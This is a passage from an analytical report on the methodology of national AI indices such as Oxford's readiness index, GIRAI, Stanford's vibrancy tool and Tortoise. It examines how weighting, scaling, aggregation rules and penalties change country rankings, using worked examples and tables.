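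European law is another shared cause. Iida and colleagues attribute the EU's strength in policy capacity, governance and resilience to its AI legislation, and GIRAI can count the same legislation for each member state. This may partly explain why France, Germany and the Netherlands do so well on both indices. Their success on both is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the same regulation may have raised their scores on each.

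### A comparison with sustainability ratings

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement between AI indices comes from scope and how much from measurement. Researchers have done this for ESG ratings, which investors widely use to assess companies on environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares ratings from six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

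The researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use or labour practices. They estimated the weight that each agency gave to each category, then split the difference between any two ratings of a company into three parts:

R_A − R_B = scope + measurement + weight

Scope differences arise when only one agency covers a category. Measurement differences arise when agencies score the same category differently, and weight differences arise when they give a shared category different importance.

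For example, suppose two institutes rate Corland, and each gives equal weight to two items. Institute A scores broadband at 90 and human oversight at 50, for a total of 70. Institute B scores human oversight at 70 and the rule of law at 30, for a total of 50. The scope part, which comes from the items only one institute counts, is 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 30 = 30 points. The measurement part, which comes from their different scores for human oversight, is 0.5 × (50 − 70) = −10 points. The weight part is zero. These add up to the 20-point difference between the totals. The measurement part offsets some of the scope part, so similar totals don't prove that two institutes agree about the details.

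Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement among the six agencies to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. Something similar could happen in GIRAI, where researchers in each country collect and code the evidence for many indicators. To prevent this, several layers of reviewers check the coding, including a central team that compares countries.

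These results suggest that two AI indices could still disagree widely if their publishers agreed on topics and weights. Levy Yeyati's finding that indices disagree even about innovation and research also suggests this. To understand why a country's ranks differ, it therefore makes sense to compare how the indices score a shared topic before debating the weights.

The percentages do not carry over to AI indices. ESG agencies claim to rate the same broad quality, whereas Oxford and GIRAI are explicitly designed to measure different things, so scope probably matters more between them. The split between scope, measurement and weight also depends on how finely researchers divide the categories. Counting ethics principles rather than democratic accountability is a difference in measurement if both belong to one "AI governance" category, but a difference in scope if they are separate categories.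 The 6% average for weight is a poor guide to pairs with close scores, such as Corland and Vessia, whose order reversed after a small change in weights.

### The argument over "governance"

The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which supply GIRAI's rule of law score, have also had critics. Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay developed them at the World Bank in the 1990s. The indicators combine surveys and expert judgements into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption.

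In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010), Melissa Thomas argued that the indicators' developers had not shown that the scores measure what they are named for, and that the underlying concepts were too unclear for anyone to check whether they do. The rule of law score, for example, covers courts and contracts, but also the likelihood of crime and violence. A country with safe streets and obedient judges could therefore earn a middling score, and so could one with dangerous streets and independent judges. Users who care about limits on state power would want to tell those countries apart.

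In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010), Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack tested statistically whether the six scores measure separate things. They found that the scores seemed to reflect a single broad concept. If so, an index that uses the rule of law score may really be using a general impression of how well run a country is.

Kaufmann, Kraay and their colleague Massimo Mastruzzi replied that Thomas's test of validity was not a useful way to judge governance indicators, and that she had offered almost no evidence that theirs failed it. They have also argued that readers should expect the six scores to move together because the things they measure affect one another. For example, better accountability may reduce corruption.

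The second argument is a fair answer to Langbein and Knack, since height and weight are also correlated but are different things. The reply to Thomas is less convincing, because a user who doesn't know what a score is supposed to measure can't tell whether a surprising result is a discovery or an error. Oxford's Governance pillar has the same problem. Saudi Arabia's score of 93.21 may be right if governance means having principles and structures, and badly wrong if it means that people can challenge decisions made with AI.

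GIRAI's statistical problem is almost the opposite of the one Langbein and Knack described. The index averages the rule of law and low-carbon electricity into one score for the background conditions of ethics and sustainability, but Adeleke and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.14 between the two. A low correlation is not necessarily a fault, because a publisher can define a concept as the sum of unrelated parts. But then only the definition can justify including each part, and GIRAI defines responsible AI broadly enough to include almost anything that serves the public good.

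## How weights change the order

Two publishers can agree on every indicator and still rank countries differently because they give the indicators different weights. In the invented example of Corland and Vessia, shifting the weights by five percentage points changed the leader. Some rankings in published indices are just as fragile, while others would stay the same under almost any choice of weights.

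### Where weights come from

Many publishers give everything the same weight. According to UCLA, the 2024 edition of Oxford's index took a plain average of the indicators within each dimension, the dimensions within each pillar, and the three pillars. GIRAI also weights indicators equally within each pillar and dimension.

Other publishers ask experts to set the weights. One method is budget allocation, in which each participant divides 100 points among the parts of the index. Adeleke and colleagues describe how GIRAI's core team did this for the first edition, considering each part's relevance to responsible AI and to policy, and the quality of its data. The team gave government frameworks and actions 80% of the weight and non-state actors 20%. The second edition has different pillars but follows the same reasoning.

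| GIRAI pillar | Weight | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | 60% | Government policy and regulation are the main drivers of responsible AI |
| Civil society engagement | 10% | Its influence on policy is indirect, and its data are less comparable between countries |
| Enabling conditions | 30% | They affect whether responsible governance is feasible and effective |

Adeleke and colleagues call the first of these reasons a core assumption. Someone who thought that independent courts or campaigners did more to keep AI in check could defend very different weights. Civil society has a low weight partly because the publishers judge the data to be weak, and they expect to raise it as the data improve. A country with active campaigners could then move up the ranking even if its campaigning stayed the same.

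Expert weights can also be almost equal. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) assesses how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI. It gives 20% each to the policy environment and to the readiness of professions such as medicine and law, because shortcomings there would have the most immediate consequences. The other four categories get 15% each. A country that averages 30 points more on the two heavier categories than on the other four scores only 2 points higher than it would with equal weights.

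*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) lists Tortoise's 2023 weights as 26% for research, 24% for commercial ventures, 15% for talent, 14% for development, 11% for infrastructure, 6% for the operating environment and 4% for government strategy. Tortoise bases these weights partly on data quality, giving an indicator less weight when many countries lack data for it, because it has to fill the gaps with estimates. This limits the effect of bad estimates, but it also favours subjects that are easy to count, even though the completeness of a country's data is a poor guide to how much a subject matters.

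Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between countries, so it tends to give high weights to indicators that rise and fall together. Other methods give such indicators lower weights because they treat the overlap as repetition. The data cannot show whether overlapping indicators confirm each other or count the same thing twice, so whoever builds the scorecard has to make that judgment when choosing a method.

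A third statistical approach, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest possible score. Without limits on the weights, Denmark would tie with the United States on Oxford's index, because Denmark has the highest score for resilience and the method could put all of its weight there. Publishers who use the method therefore have to set limits, which requires the judgement they hoped to avoid.

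### The United States and Denmark

Oxford's pillar scores, which Iida and colleagues publish for every country, show how far the weights would have to move to change the leader.

| Pillar | United States | Denmark | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 92.50 | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| AI Infrastructure | 91.77 | 59.51 | 78.36 |
| Governance | 82.50 | 94.02 | 91.14 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 92.87 | 85.26 | 49.02 |
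| Development and Diffusion | 88.16 | 58.91 | 74.67 |
| Resilience | 78.28 | 90.01 | 77.34 |
| **Plain average** | **87.68** | **80.04** | **77.17** |

Denmark beats the United States on Governance and Resilience, the two pillars closest to the concerns of a safety index. It averages 92.02 on them, against 80.39 for the United States. On the other four pillars, the United States averages 91.33 and Denmark 74.05. Let w be the combined weight on Governance and Resilience, split equally between them, with the rest split equally among the other four. The two countries tie when:

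80.39w + 91.33(1 − w) = 92.02w + 74.05(1 − w)

w = (91.33 − 74.05) / [(91.33 − 74.05) + (92.02 − 80.39)] = 17.28/28.91 ≈ 0.60

Equal weights put a third of the total on these two pillars, and that share would have to rise to 60% before Denmark overtook the United States. Such a weighting would be strange in an index of readiness, but less so in an index of how well countries govern AI. GIRAI puts 60% of its weight on government policy alone.

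As shown earlier, Denmark also leads if the average leaves out the AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar. It would still lead if the two pillars together had less than about 11% of the weight and the other four shared the rest equally.

Both changes are large, which suggests the American lead over Denmark is fairly secure within this set of pillars. If every combination of the six weights were equally likely, the United States would have about an 87% chance of coming out ahead. No choice of weights would put Singapore or Canada ahead of the United States, since neither country beats it on any pillar.

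### China, Denmark and Oxford's weights

On a plain average of the six pillars, Denmark scores almost three points higher than China. Oxford nevertheless ranks China 8th and Denmark 11th, so the current edition's ranking can't be based on a plain average. Its ranking tables list the pillar scores without weights, and a search found no official weights.

The published results do allow an estimate. These weights fit well:

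| Pillar | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure | 25% |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% |
| Governance | 15% |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% |
| Policy Capacity | 10% |
| Resilience | 10% |

News coverage of the superseded December 2025 version can be used to check the estimated weights, because it gives both total and pillar scores for some countries. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports a total of 57.76 for the Philippines. The estimated weights also give 57.76, while a plain average gives 61.95. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reports a total of 34.38 for Lebanon. The estimated weights again match to two decimal places, while a plain average gives 33.56.

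Two totals alone cannot determine six weights. But the same weights also reproduce the order of the first 30 countries in the corrected version, including Estonia and Brazil, whose estimated scores are only 0.01 apart. The true weights are therefore probably these or very close to them, though Oxford has not confirmed this.

With these weights, the first 11 countries compare as follows:

| Country | Oxford rank | Score, estimated weights | Score, equal weights | Rank, equal weights |
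|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 88.37 | 87.68 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 80.81 | 82.96 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 77.75 | 80.91 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 77.18 | 79.86 | 6 |
| South Korea | 5 | 76.89 | 80.46 | 4 |
| Germany | 6 | 76.78 | 78.58 | 8 |
| Singapore | 7 | 76.41 | 78.47 | 9 |
| China | 8 | 76.27 | 77.17 | 12 |
| Australia | 9 | 75.73 | 79.56 | 7 |
| Norway | 10 | 74.84 | 78.32 | 10 |
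| Denmark | 11 | 74.75 | 80.04 | 5 |

Weighting the six pillars equally would lift Denmark six places and drop China four. China leads Denmark by 19 points on AI Infrastructure and 16 on Development and Diffusion, and these two pillars carry half of the estimated weight, compared with a third under equal weights. Denmark's biggest advantage is 36 points on Public Sector Adoption, which carries only 15%. If the other four pillars shared the remaining weight equally, China would pass Denmark once the combined weight of AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion reached about 43%. Oxford's apparent choice of 50% and the 33% from equal weights are both easy to defend, but China ranks higher under the first and Denmark under the second.

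The weights matter much less for the top three, which keep their places. The weights also account for little of China's climb from 23rd in the 2024 edition to 8th. With equal weights, China would still have reached 12th, so most of the climb must come from new indicators, new data or real change.

If the estimate is right, Oxford's index also gives industry more weight than its list of pillars suggests. Governance and Resilience together carry 25% of the weight rather than a third, and the American lead over Denmark grows from less than 8 points to almost 14. With the estimated proportions within each group unchanged, Denmark would overtake the United States only if Governance and Resilience together carried about 65%.

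### Weight and importance

An indicator's stated weight can be a poor guide to how much it actually moves the ranking. Statisticians including Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli have studied this gap, and William Becker and colleagues later looked for ways to close it.

One cause is that scores on some indicators vary more than scores on others. Suppose four countries receive scores for broadband and human oversight of AI, with a weight of 50% on each:

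| Country | Broadband | Human oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| B | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| D | 80 | 52 | 66 |

The totals rank the countries in the same order as their broadband scores. Human oversight has half the weight, but every country scores about 50 on it, so it barely affects the order.

The variance of a set of scores, Var, measures how widely they spread around their average. The covariance of two sets, Cov, measures how far they vary together. For a weighted sum S, the share of the variance that comes from indicator i is:

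share_i = w_i Cov(x_i, S) / Var(S)

The shares add up to 1. In the example, broadband accounts for more than 99% of the variance and human oversight for less than 1%.

Correlation between indicators also affects how much each one influences the index. Suppose an index has three indicators with equal weights and equally spread scores. Two of them have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the third is unrelated to both. Each of the first two then accounts for about 40% of the variance in the index, and the third for only 21%. A country that does well on one of the correlated pair usually does well on the other too, so both raise its overall score.

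The next table applies the formula to Oxford's top ten countries using the estimated weights, with and without the United States.

| Pillar | Estimated weight | Share of variance, top ten | Share without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 41% | 30% |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 45% | 23% |
| Governance | 15% | −6% | 9% |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 20% | 42% |
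| Policy Capacity | 10% | −2% | −21% |
| Resilience | 10% | 2% | 18% |

A negative share means that, among the top ten countries, those with higher scores on that pillar tend to have lower totals. The two industrial pillars account for 86% of the variance in this group's totals, though they have only half the weight. Governance has a slightly negative share, mainly because the United States has by far the highest total but scores lower on Governance than most of the others.

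Without the United States, Public Sector Adoption becomes the most important pillar, with an effective importance nearly three times its weight. France's very high score and China's very low one account for most of this. These shares are based on only nine or ten countries, so one unusual country can change them a great deal. Effective importance is a limited measure because it depends on which countries are compared. A publisher can tune the weights so that each pillar has its intended importance across 195 countries, and one or two pillars can still decide the order at the top.

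GIRAI's publishers found that their indicator for fairness and non-discrimination has a correlation of 0.93 with its dimension, while the indicator for environmental impact has a correlation of only 0.70, although the two carry equal weight. Adeleke and colleagues considered lowering the weight of the first and raising that of the second, but kept equal weights because these are simpler and easier to communicate.

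### Random weights on the Tortoise index

Campello and colleagues tested how much Tortoise's 2023 ranking of 62 countries depends on its weights. They first raised the weight on infrastructure from 11% to 12% and lowered the weight on the operating environment from 6% to 5%. Canada and South Korea, in 5th and 6th place, swapped positions.

They then dropped Tortoise's weights altogether. They repeatedly drew a random weight for each of the seven dimensions, ranked the countries after each draw, and placed one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws. In a second version, the weights were still random but had to keep Tortoise's order, with research always the heaviest and government strategy the lightest.

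| Country | Tortoise's rank | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | Below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | Below 10 |

The first three countries keep their places in both versions. The United Kingdom stays 4th only if research and commercial ventures keep their heavy weights. South Korea ranges from 4th to 9th, presumably because it does relatively well on dimensions that Tortoise gives little weight. Across the full list, the ranking from unrestricted random weights reverses the order of about 30% of the country pairs in Tortoise's ranking.

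The results are good evidence that the middle of the top ten is unstable, but weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that a ranking from random weights is more robust and less subjective than Tortoise's. Drawing every weight from the same random distribution gives each dimension the same weight on average, so the result is likely to resemble a ranking with equal weights. The researchers also judged robustness by how closely each ranking matched the random draws, a test that almost inevitably favours a ranking that summarises those draws.

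Campello and colleagues also found that research, the dimension with the most weight, has a correlation of 0.86 with commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent. They argue that Tortoise therefore counts much of the same information more than once and should give research less weight.

Lowering the weight on research might have less effect than one would expect. If scores on all seven dimensions were equally spread, the correlations that the researchers report would imply a correlation of 0.96 between research and Tortoise's total score. Equal weights would cut the weight on research from 26% to 14%, but the correlation would still be 0.89, the highest of any dimension. Under Tortoise's own weights, development and commercial ventures would have almost the same correlation with the total, 0.90 and 0.91, though their weights are 14% and 24%.

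To correct for overlap, the researchers used the Choquet integral, a formula that adjusts a weighted sum for how its parts interact. For two overlapping dimensions, it simplifies to:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + (k/2)|x₁ − x₂|

Here k is the strength of the overlap. With equal weights and k = 0.2, a country that scores 80 on research and 40 on commercial ventures gets 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64, while a country that scores 60 on both gets 60. The formula treats the two dimensions as partial substitutes, so a high score on one can make up for much of a low score on the other.

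With Tortoise's weights, one version of the correction for overlapping dimensions swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany. It left the rest of the top ten unchanged but reversed the order of about 21% of country pairs across the full list. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the dimensions overlap. If research and commercial scores both reflect the same underlying strength, counting both in full exaggerates it. But if a country needs both and one helps produce the other, a country with both deserves full credit for each.

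### Are equal weights neutral?

Publishers often defend equal weights as the neutral choice when nobody can prove that one part of an index matters more than another. Equal weights are also transparent, and a government that dislikes its rank cannot complain that the publisher gave more weight to its rivals' strengths.

Even equal weights set the relative value of each part of a scorecard. On Oxford's index, they would make one more point for computing power and networks worth as much as one more point for protecting people from AI's harms. Someone who cares mostly about safety, or mostly about growth, would reject that valuation.

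Equal weighting also depends on how the publisher groups the indicators. GIRAI's enabling conditions include five indicators for trust and safety but only two for ethics and sustainability, and each group has the same total weight. So a country's cybersecurity counts for 1.2% of its score before any deduction for misuse, while its share of low-carbon electricity counts for 3%. Moving one indicator to another group would change this difference. Giving all 15 enabling conditions the same weight would remove it, but trust and safety would then count two and a half times as much as ethics and sustainability within that pillar.

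Equal weights can also differ considerably from the ones a publisher chose. In GIRAI's robustness tests, switching to equal pillar weights changed the ranking more than using random weights within a set range did, because equal weights more than triple civil society's share of the total weight.

A better argument for equal weights is that they are hard to rig. With six pillars and a free choice of weights, a publisher who has seen the scores could rank Denmark 5th or 11th and plausibly justify either rank. Equal weights remove much of that freedom, although the publisher can still choose how to group the indicators. Publicly committing to unequal weights before collecting scores would give similar protection and let the publisher explain why some things should count for more.

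## How scores are scaled and combined

After choosing indicators and weights, a publisher has to put the indicators on one scale and combine them. Either step alone can reverse a ranking.

### One extreme leader

Stanford's AI vibrancy tool shows how a dominant country affects a min-max scale. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues shortened the list of indicators for the 2025 edition, in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. Ullah gives the resulting top ten in *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*.

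| Rank | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 |
| 2 | China | 36.95 |
| 3 | India | 21.59 |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 |
| 6 | Singapore | 16.43 |
| 7 | Spain | 16.37 |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 16.06 |
| 9 | Japan | 16.04 |
| 10 | Canada | 15.56 |

The United States leads China by almost 42 points, while less than two points separate the seven countries from South Korea to Canada. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* notes that score differences are small across much of the top 20, so well-aimed policy could quickly change a country's rank. When scores are this close, small changes unrelated to policy could also change a country's rank.

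The scale itself causes some of the bunching. In 2025 the United States released 50 notable AI models, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI. The table shows these counts, and the two models from the invented country Vessia, on three scales, assuming the lowest country released none. The logarithmic scale is 100 × ln(1 + x)/ln(51), where x is the number of models, and the rank scale spaces 36 countries evenly.

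| Country | Models | Min-max | Logarithmic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 30 | 60 | 87 | 97 |
| South Korea | 5 | 10 | 46 | 94 |
| Vessia | 2 | 4 | 28 | Below 94 |

On the min-max scale, every country outside the top two scores between 0 and 10. The indicator does little to separate those countries, so their order depends mostly on other indicators. On the logarithmic scale, a country's first few models add much more to its score than its last few. The logarithmic scale is suited to measuring whether a country can build models at all, and min-max to measuring who dominates the field.

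Even on the min-max scale, small changes can reorder countries whose scores are close. If notable models carried 5% of the total weight, one more model would add 0.1 points to a country's score, enough to put Spain ahead of Singapore, or Japan ahead of the United Arab Emirates.

A leading country with an extreme value can also reverse the order of two other countries. Suppose Corland has four notable models and scores 50 for its rules on human oversight, while Vessia has two notable models and scores 60. The oversight scale has fixed bounds, and an index weights the two indicators equally.

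| Countries in the sample | Corland, models | Vessia, models | Corland, total | Vessia, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States and China | 8 | 4 | 29 | 32 |
| Without them | 80 | 40 | 65 | 50 |

Vessia leads when the sample includes the two giants, and Corland leads when it doesn't, although neither country has changed.

Publishers can guard against this by checking for extreme values. Adeleke and colleagues adjust an indicator if its skewness (how lopsided the values are) exceeds 2 and its kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are) exceeds 3.5. None of GIRAI's 15 background indicators exceeded both thresholds. The model counts would easily exceed both, with a skewness of about 4 and a kurtosis of about 20 if the other 33 countries in Stanford's sample had released no models. The method Fattorini and colleagues published in 2024 converts raw values directly to min-max scores.

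The size of a gap between two scores on a min-max scale is hard to interpret by itself. The United States scores twice as high as China, but that does not mean it has twice as much AI activity, because zero on this scale means the lowest value in the sample, not the absence of AI.

Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports results from the *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026*, a capability index of 46 countries that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiled with Peking University. The index gives the United States 78.44 points, almost the same as Stanford does, but differs from Stanford on China, which it gives 60.49. The third country is 20.5 points behind China.

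Between the 2023 and 2024 data, the American lead over China grew from 29.9 to 41.7 points on Stanford's tool but shrank from 22.0 to 20.0 on the Chinese index. Stanford changed its indicators between those editions, so some of the growth may come from that change rather than from either country. Whether one of these gaps is good evidence of who is catching up therefore depends partly on how the publisher scaled it.

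### Four ways to combine scores

Once the indicators share a scale, the publisher needs a rule for combining them. In these formulas, x_i is a country's score on pillar i and w_i is that pillar's weight.

| Rule | Formula | How much compensation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A = Σ w_i x_i | Full: a point gained offsets a point lost, adjusted for weights |
| Geometric mean | G = Π x_i^(w_i) | Partial: losses on a weak pillar cost more, and a zero makes the total zero |
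| Weakest pillar | M = min(x_i) | None |
| Penalty | P = m × A, with m below 1 for misconduct | Full within A, and a higher A can also make up for the penalty |

With capability and safeguards weighted equally, Corland leads Vessia on the arithmetic mean, by 60 to 57.5. But Vessia leads on the geometric mean, with √(50 × 65) = 57.0 to Corland's √(80 × 40) = 56.6.

The same thing happens with real scores. The pillar scores for the United Arab Emirates and India come from Iida and colleagues, and the last three rows combine them with equal weights.

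| | United Arab Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 73.00 | 96.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 73.77 | 63.31 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 64.03 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 97.27 | 79.07 |
| Development and Diffusion | 57.34 | 54.85 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 59.46 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **69.51** | **69.45** |
| **Geometric mean** | **67.43** | **68.17** |
| **Weakest pillar** | **43.15** | **54.85** |

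The Emirates lead narrowly on the arithmetic mean because their very high score for public sector adoption makes up for their low score for resilience. Under the geometric mean, the country would need to gain about 2.25 points on adoption (97.27/43.15) to offset a one-point loss on resilience, and its adoption score can rise by only 2.73 points.

A useful approximation shows how much unevenness costs:

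G ≈ A − s²/(2A)

Here s² is the variance of a country's pillar scores. The geometric mean lowers the Emirates' score by about 2.1 points and India's by 1.3. For countries with profiles like these, it can reverse a lead of a fraction of a point but not a lead of several points.

Oxford's official ranking places the Emirates 19th and India 27th, and switching to a geometric mean alone would probably not change their order. With the weights estimated earlier, which favour infrastructure and industry, the Emirates lead India by 69.9 to 66.6 on the arithmetic mean and by 68.2 to 65.5 on the geometric mean. The reversal in the table requires both a geometric mean and equal weights.

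The weakest-pillar rule, which ranks each country by its lowest pillar score, has much larger effects. The United States would stay first, with 78.28 points to the United Kingdom's 68.46, but China would fall from 8th to 27th because of its 49.02 for public sector adoption. That score is based on limited public information, which makes China's rank under this rule less reliable.

A geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero. Eighteen countries score 0.00 for policy capacity on Oxford's index, including Bolivia, which ranks 139th. A geometric mean would tie all eighteen for last place, so Bolivia would tie with South Sudan despite scoring higher on every other pillar.

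### The Human Development Index

The best-known argument over these rules is about the Human Development Index, a combined measure of health, education and income that the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. In 2010 the Programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put a very low value on longer lives in poor countries. The objection follows from the mathematics. The index uses the logarithm of income, so the extra income per person that would raise a country's score as much as one more year of life expectancy is about:

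y ln(y/y_min) / (L − L_min)

In this formula, y is income per person and L is life expectancy. In 2010 the lower bounds, y_min and L_min, were $163 and 20 years. An extra year of life was worth about $19 in a country with an income of $500 and a life expectancy of 50, and about $3,700 in one with $40,000 and 80 years. The old formula and its bounds gave about $50 and $4,000, so the change cut the value of a year of life by more than half in the poor country but only slightly in the rich one.

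Defenders of the new formula replied that nobody should read the index as a price for human life. That is a reasonable statement of purpose, but a government trying to raise its score would still face these trade-offs.

The objection matters for AI indices because a geometric mean gives a country the most credit for improving its weakest pillar. Corland would gain most by improving its safeguards. Vessia's weaker pillar is capability, so one more point there would raise its score as much as 1.3 points of safeguards. A publisher who wants to stop countries from trading safety for capability might therefore choose a geometric mean and find that it encourages that trade in countries with strong safeguards and weak capability.

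### GIRAI's penalty for misuse

GIRAI uses arithmetic means throughout and then applies its penalty for governments' unacceptable uses of AI, which depends on the number of documented cases.

| Documented cases | Multiplier | Final score if the raw score is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 |

Each additional case lowers the score by less than the one before, and a fifth doesn't lower it at all. Researchers can record at most one case in each of seven categories, so a government with ten biometric surveillance systems gets the same deduction as a government with one. The penalty is a percentage of the raw score, so countries with higher raw scores lose more points. With four cases, a country with a raw score of 90 loses 9 points, while one with a raw score of 20 loses 2.

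Adeleke and colleagues say in their main text that the penalty is meant to ensure that governance failures are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere, but in their technical annex they use the weaker phrase "not fully offset".

The penalty does not achieve the stronger aim, because a country can offset it by adding policy initiatives. A country with a raw score of 60 and one documented case needs to raise its raw score to 62.5 to have a score of 60 after the penalty. It could gain those 2.5 points by raising its AI Policy score by about 4.2 points. Each government initiative is worth 2 of the 22 points for a policy subject, so about eight new initiatives spread across the 17 subjects would be enough. Offsetting four cases would take around 21 initiatives. Even without new initiatives, a country with a raw score of 60 and four cases would rank above one with a raw score of 53 and no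 cases.

The weaker aim is easier to defend, because the deduction always leaves a country with less than its full score, however much it improves, and small deductions can matter where scores are close. Only 1.7 points separate the United States in 27th place from Kyrgyzstan in 31st, so a 4% cut would lower a country in that range by about 2 points and at least four places. But if some uses of AI are unacceptable, it is odd that a few training programmes can make up for them. Unlike a percentage deduction, a cap on the final score would prevent this.

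### Rules that use only ranks

Another way to avoid the problems of scaling is to use a rank-based rule, which compares countries only by their order on each indicator or pillar. An extreme leader then can't push the other countries' scores into a narrow range, but a lead of 20 models counts the same as a lead of one.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied elections, found that majorities of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking matches every majority. An index can have the same problem if each pillar counts as a voter and each country as a candidate.

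Oxford's index contains a real example. South Korea, Germany and Singapore rank 5th, 6th and 7th.

| Pillar | South Korea | Germany | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 96.00 | 84.50 | 85.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 68.21 | 73.28 | 74.46 |
| Governance | 90.73 | 91.17 | 78.30 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 79.23 | 82.89 | 92.50 |
| Development and Diffusion | 65.88 | 66.24 | 64.15 |
| Resilience | 82.71 | 73.37 | 76.42 |

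Germany beats South Korea on four of the six pillars, South Korea beats Singapore on four, and Singapore beats Germany on four. The cycle remains under the estimated weights, because the three winners lead on pillars with 80%, 60% and 60% of the weight, respectively.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, though sometimes with ties. On each pillar, a country gets one point for every country it beats. With only these three countries, each gets 6 points. Adding a fourth breaks the tie, but the resulting ranking depends on which country is added.

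| Country added | South Korea | Germany | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| China | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Australia | 8 | 10 | 9 |

South Korea is the best of the three when China joins the list and the worst when Australia does.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rank-based rule can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more candidates, no rule can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

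- produce a complete and consistent order;
- put A above B whenever every voter does;
- decide between A and B without regard to how voters rank other candidates;
- prevent any single voter from always deciding the result.

For an index, the third condition means that adding Australia should not change the order of Germany and South Korea. The last condition means that no single pillar should determine every comparison. In GIRAI, AI Policy has 60% of the weight. If the pillars holding a majority of the weight determined the order of each pair of countries, AI Policy alone would determine it whenever the two countries' AI Policy scores differed. This would eliminate cycles, but civil society and enabling conditions could only break ties.

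Arrow's theorem covers only rules that discard the distances between scores, so it does not rule out good indices. A weighted mean on scales with fixed bounds can satisfy suitably translated versions of all four conditions, but the publisher has to decide how many points of infrastructure are worth one point of resilience. If the scale is instead min-max, based on the sample's own extremes, the mean no longer fully satisfies the conditions, which is why the order of Corland and Vessia depended on the United States and China.

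### GIRAI's audit

GIRAI's publishers had the index tested against many of these alternatives, using a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways.

| Part of the method | Versions tested | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Five linear methods and two non-linear ones | 7 |
| Weights | GIRAI's, equal, and random within a set range | × 3 |
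| Combining the pillars | Arithmetic or geometric mean | × 2 |
| Subtotal | | 42 |
| Rules based on indicator ranks | Median rank, average rank, and Borda counts with two sets of weights | + 4 |
| Copeland's rule | Head-to-head comparisons of pillar scores | + 1 |
| **Total** | | **47** |

Replacing one linear scale with another changed countries' rankings the least, as long as the index still used an arithmetic mean. Changing the weights had a larger effect, and using methods based on indicator ranks had a larger one still. Copeland's rule and geometric means changed the rankings the most.

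Adeleke and colleagues give two reasons why the geometric mean was the hardest test. The survey data contain many zeros, because many countries have no laws, programmes or civil society work on a subject. Many countries also score much better on some pillars than on others. The geometric mean had the strongest effect when combined with equal weights.

To handle the zeros, the audit added 50 to every pillar score, took the geometric mean, and then subtracted 50. With equal weights, a country that scores 90 and 10 on two pillars gets 41.7 by this method, compared with an arithmetic mean of 50 and an ordinary geometric mean of 30. An ordinary geometric mean would probably have changed the ranking even more.

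The published rank intervals come from 15 versions of the index, which combine the five linear scales with the three sets of weights and always use an arithmetic mean. The intervals exclude all the geometric and rank-based results. The publishers drop each country's highest and lowest rank, leaving 13. They argue that these versions respect the structure of the index and are easier to interpret. They also regard letting high scores offset low ones as vital in a field where most countries have only begun to make policy.

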